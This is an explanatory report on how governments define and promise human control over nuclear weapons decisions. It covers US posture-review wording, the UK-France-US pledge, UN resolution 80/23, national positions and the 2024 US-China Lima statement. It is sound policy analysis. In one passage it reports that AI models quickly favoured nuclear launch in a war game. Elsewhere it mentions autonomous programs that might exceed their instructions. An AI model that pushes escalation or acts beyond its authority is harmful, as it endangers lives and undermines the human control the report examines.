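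In 2012, the same year as the directive, the Pentagon adopted a definition that might have filled the gap in the review. The Arms Control Association factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, by Mia Clarke (2026), cites this definition, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". This works for executing an order, where somebody has to authorise an attack on a target, but not for informing the president, because an officer who judges whether a radar track is a missile is not selecting or engaging a target. Clarke adds that there are still no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations.

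### Where the wording came from

Senior American officers had expressed similar views for years. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's bomber and ICBM command, said he liked having a person in the loop in the future B-21 bomber, particularly for its nuclear mission. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted the armed forces to adopt AI widely. But in September 2019, a month after Lowther and McGiffin's article appeared, he named nuclear command and control as the one area where he would hold back.

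In 2021, the idea became a formal recommendation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had created. The commission regarded human authorisation as existing US policy and wanted the next posture review to affirm it publicly. As Clarke recounts, it recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China on how AI affects stability in a crisis.

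The commission's wording, which the department did not adopt, would have reserved one act, authorisation, exclusively for humans. The department promised human participation in a much longer series of actions, but participation is a weaker requirement than exclusive control. Software could produce most of an attack assessment, and a human who approved the result would still be in the loop.

The review's wording is closer to that of a paper the United States, Britain and France submitted to a treaty conference in August 2022, which also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions. It is not clear which text was written first. The paper appeared two months before the public version of the review, but Kimball wrote that the Pentagon had held back that version for nearly seven months, so officials may have settled on the classified review's wording before the paper appeared.

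### A policy that a president can drop

The review's commitment to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions is executive policy. The Pentagon coordinated the review and Biden approved it, but Congress did not vote on it and no other country is a party to it. A later president can abandon any part of it without anyone's approval. Biden's administration used the same review to reverse policies of the first Trump administration. It cancelled a proposed nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines, and removed "hedge against an uncertain future" from the formal roles of nuclear weapons.

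Officers take their instructions from nuclear weapons guidance approved by the president and plans approved by the defense secretary, rather than from the review. The department said in the review that it would update the guidance to match the new policy, and the review informed an update in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). If the updated guidance requires a human in the loop, officers have to comply until a president changes it. But the guidance is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review's commitment became an instruction.

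In December 2024, Congress put part of the policy into the annual defence law, in a statement on AI. The statement refers to "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" but does not mention informing those decisions. The promise to keep a human in the loop while officials assess an attack and brief the president still depends on the executive branch alone.

### What officials have said since January 2025

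On 3 March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the second Trump administration had chosen not to write a new posture review. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* quotes him as adding that "the declaratory policy and so forth from the first Trump term was very good". Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. Colby's remark could suggest a return to the 2018 position, but it is unclear how it bears on human control. The 2022 review's "Declaratory Policy" passage covers the circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons, while the sentence on the human in the loop comes four pages later, under the risks of escalation.

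The new administration has kept its predecessor's policy on human control, though its wording has varied. Its fullest restatement came on 21 October 2025 in the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, after several delegations had raised the subject of nuclear command and control. Saying that the aim was to make the American commitment "very clear", the US representative repeated the 2022 sentence almost exactly, omitting "in all cases" but keeping both "informing" and "executing". The transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 12th plenary meeting* (2025), also records that the United States stood by its commitment with Britain and France.

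The United States was much less willing to accept international rules on the subject. Six days later, in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), it rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance over AI". It also opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). In a joint explanation, France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and restated their commitment to human control.

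In February 2026, a senior defense official described the policy more narrowly to the *Washington Post*, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The official said that, under existing policy, every decision "on whether to employ nuclear weapons" still had to have a human in the loop, and that no policy under consideration would put such a decision "in the hands of AI". In the same story, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative thought that having a human in the loop was not enough, and asked how far AI would affect that person's decision. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had all quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons in a recent war game at King's College London, and Dean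 said that such advice could influence a person deciding whether to fire.

Dean's question is about the informing phase, which the official's wording leaves out. The omission probably does not mark a change of policy, since the official was answering a journalist. Three months later, the administration covered both phases again in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the report, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, it said the United States would retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions".

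| Statement | Where a human must be in the loop | "In all cases"? |
|---|---|---|
| Posture review, October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Reply at the United Nations, October 2025 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | No |
| Official's comment to the press, February 2026 | All decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons | No |
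| National report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |

The May 2026 report restored "in all cases" but dropped "all actions critical to". This may be only an editor's shortening, but it allows a weaker reading. The 2022 wording requires a human for every critical action, while under the new wording one officer who reviewed a finished assessment might be enough for the whole informing phase. The change could also make the commitment stricter, because without the word "critical" officials can no longer exempt a task by calling it minor. The administration has not explained which reading it intended.

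The commander of STRATCOM has described a growing role for AI in the same phase. In a March 2026 statement that Kimball quoted in his speech for the Arms Control Association, the commander linked the use of AI in analysing data to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. In October 2024, his predecessor said that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage" and pointed to better integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. These uses of AI don't break the 2022 promise if analysts still judge what the software produces. But the promise doesn't define "critical", and this matters more as software takes on more tasks, because it is unclear which results a person must still approve.

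Policy on the use of nuclear weapons is also under revision. The Pentagon began a smaller "nuclear strategy review" instead of a posture review. *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) described it as a closely held "mini review". Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, previewed it on 5 August 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Colby spoke of limited nuclear options that would not draw the United States into "an inexorable spiral". Later that month, the Pentagon was still planning its changes to the employment guidance.

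Officials disclosed nothing in August that suggested a smaller role for humans. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) quotes Colby as saying that the "relook at the employment guidance" was more about the responsibilities of STRATCOM's commander and the authorities of the defense secretary. New guidance could therefore change which officials prepare and carry out a president's decision, even if the public promise to keep a human in the loop stays the same.

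## What have Britain, France and other states promised?

Britain and France made their promise jointly with the United States on 29 July 2022, three months before the Pentagon published its posture review. The promise is one item in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper that the three governments wrote for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and commits its other members not to have nuclear weapons. Members review the treaty roughly every five years, and the pandemic had delayed the 2020 review to August 2022.

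Members without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-armed members have been slow to disarm. In the paper, the three governments responded by listing what they already do to reduce the danger. They also set themselves apart from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and whose nuclear rhetoric they called irresponsible.

### What the three governments wrote

In paragraph 5(vii), they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy". Like the passage in the American review, the paper does not mention artificial intelligence.

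The joint wording matches the American text in referring to informing and executing, but it describes the human role differently. The American review requires a human "in the loop", so the process has to wait for a person. The joint wording might also allow a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can halt an automated process, since that person arguably has control over it. But it may be stricter about what the person must be able to do, because an officer who approves whatever a computer puts forward is in the loop but has little meaningful control. The three governments defined neither "control" nor "involvement".

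The joint text also has "sovereign decisions" where the American review has "decisions by the President". The wording had to change somehow, since in Britain the prime minister decides. "Sovereign" also makes clear that each state decides for itself, which matters to Britain and France as nuclear powers inside an alliance. But the word does not identify a person or an office. The American text ties the promise to one elected official, whereas the joint text would fit a decision by any deputy, committee or general authorised under the state's own rules. Neither text explicitly promises that a human will make the decision itself.

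The joint promise has no equivalent of "in all cases", and it refers to nuclear "employment" but not specifically to decisions to end it. These omissions probably matter little, because "all actions" is broad and an order to stop firing is a decision about employment.

Paragraph 5(v) also bears on human control. In it, the three governments said they continue to institute procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". This is closer to a commitment than the American review's reassurance about time for deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. Britain can keep it easily, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines and British governments have said since 1998 that the submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. France relies on submarines and aircraft, so it has no silo-based missiles to launch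 before they are hit. The United States does have them, and a president who wanted to launch them before they were hit would have only minutes to decide. Each government judges for itself whether the time available is "sufficient".

In paragraph 5(vi), the three governments promised to keep nuclear weapons "under persistent positive control". The paragraph's stated purpose is to prevent "accidents, incidents and unauthorized detonations", so the phrase is probably about guarding and handling the weapons. A launch that followed a leader's standing instructions would be neither an accident nor unauthorised. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command used "positive control" for a procedure in which bombers took off on warning, flew towards the Soviet Union and turned back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. Turning back by default is the reverse of a dead-man design.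 If the three governments had meant the phrase in that sense, it would be the most useful one in the paper for judging such designs.

The three governments offered their list as elements of risk reduction that the conference "could endorse". Endorsement by the treaty's members would have given the promise more political weight and added the support of Russia and China. But the conference ended without an agreed document after Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The paper is therefore a policy statement by three governments, any of which can drop it without asking the other two.

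### Restatements by the three

Britain had already made its own promise in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. The Ministry of Defence said that, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. The word "political" suggests control by elected leaders, which the joint paper does not specify. But the British sentence does not separately cover informing or executing a decision, and its reference to AI in strategic systems leaves room for AI in the systems that do both. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee wanted the government to go further and lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

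France has made the promise mainly through the joint text. In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said that Britain and France had made the same commitment as the United States, and he invited China and Russia to match it. China agreed to a narrower version with the United States that November, but Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their promise at the United Nations on 31 October 2025, in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) read out by France. The sentence is almost unchanged from 2022, except that "long-standing policy" has become "long-standing commitment". A commitment sounds slightly firmer than a policy, though nothing else suggests that the governments meant to change the promise's status. The continuity is more significant, because Britain and the United States had both changed governments since 2022.

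### The clause in declarations on military AI

The United States also tried to spread the wording to states without nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices that it invited other governments to endorse. The first version included the nuclear clause from the three-power paper, with "we will maintain" changed to "states should maintain". The State Department revised the declaration in consultation with other governments, and the final version of November 2023 omitted the clause.

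One plausible reason is that most of the states the department hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons, so the clause made little sense for them. Some may also have been reluctant to sign a text that appeared to accept nuclear use as long as a human was involved. The deletion did not change American nuclear policy, because the posture review and the three-power paper still stood. But the declaration, which more than fifty governments went on to endorse, has no specific provision on nuclear weapons. It calls for testing, training and a way to switch off systems that do not behave as intended.

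The clause reappeared in a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a general "call to action" that both the United States and China supported, but it left out nuclear weapons. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the three-power wording on human control and involvement. The Blueprint added that the clause did not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which made the document easier for non-nuclear states to endorse.

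China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, Xi accepted a sentence that covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has never publicly accepted the wider formula. The words "informing and executing" may have been the obstacle, but the blueprint also covered many other subjects. Support for the summits then shrank. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

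### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. It began consultations on a draft resolution in July and submitted the text in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN catalogue entry for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico's representative stressed that the draft would create no new body and cost nothing. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

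The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, but it has no legal force.

Britain, France and the United States promised human control over critical actions, so a government can argue that a given task is not critical. The Assembly asked for human control over the systems themselves, whether or not they use AI, which makes that argument harder. But "oversight" is a weak word, because it covers an operator who watches an automatic system and can stop it.

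In the second paragraph, the Assembly was more specific and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons. None of the three Western governments has published the procedures that would put its promise into practice. The Assembly asked states to inform international forums about their procedures voluntarily, as far as national security allows.

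This second request applies only to systems that use AI, a term the Assembly did not define. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) takes AI to mean systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to systems that follow pre-programmed rules. An automatic trigger like the one Soviet engineers proposed in the 1980s would not count as AI under that definition, because it would only have checked whether certain sensors had registered an explosion. Only the general demand in the first paragraph would apply to it.

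Some supporters were dissatisfied too. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to seek agreement, only for the nuclear states to "turn their back" anyway. Switzerland voted in favour but noted that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. It also thought that one paragraph confused the weaknesses of AI with those of digital systems in general, since an intruder can break into either. Both delegations spoke on 3 November 2025, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

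### Why the Western nuclear powers voted against it

All nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, including the four whose earlier pledges it cites. This looks odd for Britain, France and the United States, because they used the same speech to explain their opposition and restate their own promise.

Their complaint that the resolution neglected the benefits of AI is partly justified. Its only paragraph favourable to AI is about supporting disarmament, such as through verification, and does not consider whether AI could make nuclear command systems safer. Friendly governments made the same criticism. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia also wanted more balance but voted for the draft, and its representative said in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that it sent "an important demand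 signal" about human control. A government that fully shared the main demand could also have voted for it and stated its reservations.

Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. This is an inference about motives, but it fits the text. The three governments wrote their promise themselves, so they can decide what it means. Once the Assembly has asked them to publish how they carry it out and has put the subject on the following year's agenda, other states can ask whether they have done so.

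The same day, a broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Britain and France did not, so their opposition to the nuclear resolution was not a general refusal to discuss military AI at the United Nations. The American position had hardened since the previous year, when the disarmament committee approved a similar text by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States voted in favour then.

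The nuclear resolution's preamble quotes the promise of "human control and involvement" but attributes it only to France and Britain. A different paragraph lists the United States, alongside China, as a party to the narrower promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution does not mention that the United States had also promised to keep humans involved in informing and executing such decisions.

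### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

Russia gave the most detailed objection. On 30 October 2025 its representative told the disarmament committee that separating nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that mainly states with nuclear weapons should discuss the subject. He called the draft "clearly premature" because states had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or human control. Without one, he said, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

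Russia is right that the definitions are missing, including from the American, British and French texts. But this is a reason to write clearer promises, and Russia has not proposed one. It also does not need an international definition to say whether a person must act before its own missiles are launched. The answer would be informative because outsiders still do not know how much discretion the operators of Perimeter have.

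China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani describe its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear states, so the abstention is weak evidence that China differs from them in substance. China had less reason than Russia to vote against the text, because the preamble takes note of China's pledge with the United States and urges other states to make similar pledges.

India came closest to making a new promise. Its representative told the committee on 3 November that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". India still abstained, arguing that the subject needed more deliberation, that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. The statement covers only the decision, so it would allow software to assess an attack on its own, or to carry out an order once a human had given it.

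According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan abstained because the resolution left out the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons outside command systems, and because states differ in how they manage those systems and how much they disclose. Neither reason is about whether humans must stay in control. Pakistan may have had India in mind, but its second point applies to any country with a small arsenal, because such a country has more to lose by revealing how its command system works.

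North Korea opposed the resolution. In a speech on 30 October, its representative defended the country's nuclear status and attacked passages in three other drafts, but did not discuss AI. A law that North Korea's parliament passed in September 2022 is a better guide to its policy. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system.

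No other nuclear state has published anything as close to a dead-man design as North Korea's law. Its condition is in one respect easier to meet than Perimeter's, since the command system only has to be in danger, not silent. The law does not specify how the strike would be launched. "Automatically" could mean by a machine, or by officers with standing orders to fire without waiting for Kim. North Korea may want its enemies to be unsure which it is, because such a law is meant to discourage them from trying to kill its leader.

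Israel voted against the resolution. Its statements to the committee on 30 October and 3 November dealt with other drafts. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and promising to keep humans in control of them would amount to admitting it has them.

| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
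| Britain | Against | Human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions; "human political control" at all times |
| France | Against | Human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions |
| Russia | Against | No comparable pledge; wants agreed definitions first |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Abstained | Humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons |
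| Pakistan | Abstained | No pledge in the reasons reported for its vote |
| Israel | Against | None; does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Against | Kim Jong Un commands, but the law provides for an automatic strike if the command system is in danger |

### Two treaty conferences in 2026

The three Western governments had another chance to win endorsement for their 2022 idea at the next NPT review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026. That conference also failed. On 22 May, after four weeks of talks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page draft. He called one sentence, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, "a very important reason" for the impasse. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran, while Iran rejected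 it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons". The document failed because of a dispute over something else, so the outcome does not show that members rejected human control. Still, two review conferences have now ended without the treaty's members adopting the promise. The United States made its May 2026 pledge in a national report, which needed no other state's agreement.

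The most recent appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 and bans them from having or using nuclear weapons. At the end of the treaty's first review conference, they called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). They warned about AI in early warning systems as well as in command, control and communications, so their concern extends to how an attack is assessed.

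All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, although 72 other countries attended as signatories or observers. The treaty's members have no way to press their request on governments that reject it. Asking a state to keep its nuclear weapons under human control can also sound like accepting that it will keep them. The drafters in Seoul and at the General Assembly tried to address this problem by mentioning disarmament. The conference's declaration also called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines.

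## What did the United States and China agree in 2024?

China made its pledge when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Biden had two months left in office. The two leaders talked for about 90 minutes, on subjects that included Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and American limits on chip exports. They signed nothing, but each government published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and both readouts have a line on nuclear weapons.

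According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries should preserve "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement before.

### Two summaries of one meeting

The Chinese text appeared in a report by Han and Yang, journalists at the state news agency Xinhua. A long sentence about the governance of AI ends with the clause on nuclear weapons, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which means roughly that the two countries "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". The grammar would also allow "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which could cover more than the decision to use them. But the foreign ministry's English version supports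 the first reading. Its sentence on nuclear weapons is almost identical to the White House's, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) sets the two English versions side by side.

The surrounding sentences differ more.

| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Address the risks of AI, improve its safety, cooperate, and promote AI for good | Cooperate and promote AI for good |
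| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control over the decision to use them | Maintain human control over the decision to use them |
| Other military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly | Nothing |

A government writes a readout for its own purposes, without needing the other side's approval. For example, Xi may have accepted the line on military AI and his officials may have left it out of the Chinese readout, or the Americans may have recorded more agreement than there was. The nuclear sentence is better evidence of agreement, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. Their diplomats had probably settled the wording beforehand. When a reporter suggested this to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, he did not dispute it, according to the White House transcript of his briefing.

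The sentence creates no legal obligation. The two governments did not define human control, set a period for the pledge or arrange a way to raise complaints. Either could abandon it without notifying the other. Biden and Xi only affirmed or stressed a need to maintain human control, which is weaker than the 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France that they "will maintain" it.

### What the sentence covers

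The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy since 2022 has also covered informing the president and executing the order. Three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration had told its agencies not to use AI in ways that took a human out of the loop for critical actions in either of those steps. American officials therefore had broader wording available but accepted something narrower. The public record does not show whether they offered China the broader version. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also separates the decision from the use of AI within nuclear command, control and communications, which the leaders did not mention.

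This gap matters for China because its warning system is changing. The Pentagon has reported that China is building satellites and radars that would let it fire back before incoming missiles land, a form of launch under attack. If software in that system mistook something harmless for an attack, Xi could order a launch believing he was retaliating. China would then have started a nuclear war by mistake, even though a human controlled the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

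On the other hand, "control" alone is fairly demanding. The three-power paper promises "control and involvement", and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. But the US-China sentence, like that paper, does not identify who must decide, and it sets no limit on how long before a launch the decision may be made.

The sentence does not mention AI, so taken alone it covers any machine that might replace human judgment, including a simple trigger wired to seismic and light sensors, like the one Soviet engineers designed. The context suggests a narrower meaning, because the White House placed the sentence between two others on AI, and Sullivan called it a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English item on the Chinese government's website,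 is more explicit and reports that the leaders stressed human control "instead of AI" over the decision. Either government could therefore argue that the sentence does not cover older kinds of automatic trigger. That argument would be weak, because the word "human" excludes older machines as much as AI, but the readouts do not settle the question.

### Why China had held back

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, a year earlier, newspapers predicted that they would promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but the two leaders agreed only to begin talks on AI. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan told reporters in Lima. "We had this agreement today." A reporter asked what had changed since September, when China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making.

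The talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, shortly after the State Department publicly invited China to match the Western pledge. They ended without a joint statement. American officials raised what they considered China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

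China's reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons long predates that dispute. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Chinese officials argue their arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A small arsenal is also a reason for secrecy. A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons reveals almost nothing, but one about "informing and executing" would have invited questions about China's sensors, communications and launch crews.

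China also wanted a different promise from the United States, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. China has made this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in July 2024 it proposed that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states conclude a treaty to the same effect. The United States has never adopted such a policy. To China, a pledge of human control could look like a way for the United States to appear responsible while keeping the option of striking first. China's policy also meant that it gave up little by pledging human control, since a government that intends only to retaliate has less use for a machine that decides quickly. This is less true if the government plans to retaliate before the first warheads land.

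The way the two governments presented the sentence may have made it easier for Xi to accept. China's readout included it in a passage on AI governance, a subject on which China likes to be seen as a leader. This let China make a nuclear promise without entering nuclear negotiations. Sullivan presented the sentence as progress on both AI safety and nuclear risk. He distinguished risk reduction, which tries to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which deals with the number and location of a country's weapons.

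### What the statement was worth

Sullivan did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". "You need to start somewhere," he said. He did not predict that China would take further steps. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

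GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the agreement "a big victory" for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) credited "a year of grinding diplomacy". Both are fair accounts of the negotiation, but the effort it took doesn't show how much the agreement restrains either government, and neither had announced a plan that it would stop.

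Chinese specialists have tended to treat the statement as a foundation to build on. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May 2026 that the two countries extend it to other nuclear powers, namely Britain, France and Russia, and work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling risks. Britain and France had already promised more than China has, so extending the statement matters mainly for Russia. Working out the methods is harder. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, adds that both countries should weigh the possible benefits of using it there. In practice, the two countries would then need to agree which uses are unacceptable.

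The Lima sentence identifies one such use and leaves the others open. It is a useful precedent because American and Chinese diplomats now have wording that both governments have accepted. But it led to no further talks under Biden, and to none under Trump for well over a year.

### A long gap and a new dialogue

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation, but CNAS reports that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no follow-up talks had taken place by early May 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes it as remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on the technology.

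The two countries agreed to start talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no details of their scope. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who speaks for the administration on this subject, said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. That is a different problem from a government's control of its own weapons, and much easier for rivals to discuss because neither has to answer questions about its own forces.

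### What the expert group proposed

Nuclear weapons received more attention in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS have run since October 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says the dialogue helped prepare the Geneva talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and argues that experts can explore a problem before governments have fully worked out their positions.

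In September 2026, two participants published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote from an American perspective and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University from a Chinese one. Their proposals are separate and do not form a draft treaty. Baptista and Chen (2026) summarise them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

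Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an ordered attack. The proposal addresses a danger that the Lima sentence does not cover. A program could cut the links between leaders and their forces without deciding to launch anything. If the other country had a dead-man design, the loss of those links would be one of the conditions for a launch.

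Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems. Perhaps his most useful proposal is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warned, the two countries could use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The Lima readouts already allow this, since an American official could understand control to mean a president weighing options, while a Chinese official could understand it to mean a commander approving a computer's recommendation.

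Jiang also proposed a military hotline through which one government could tell the other that an AI system had acted by accident or without permission. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing military hotline that would also apply to a new one. Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. A cyberattack on a nuclear command system might leave only minutes to act, but Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

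Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The two also divide responsibility for AI differently. China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while in the United States the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other areas of either field. The centre has started a project to identify further measures that Beijing and different American administrations might accept.

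### From nuclear weapons to military AI

Xi visited the White House about two weeks after Sisson and Jiang published their recommendations. The two governments agreed to hold another exchange on AI by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They again issued separate texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the wording is nearly the same, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government uses "AI".

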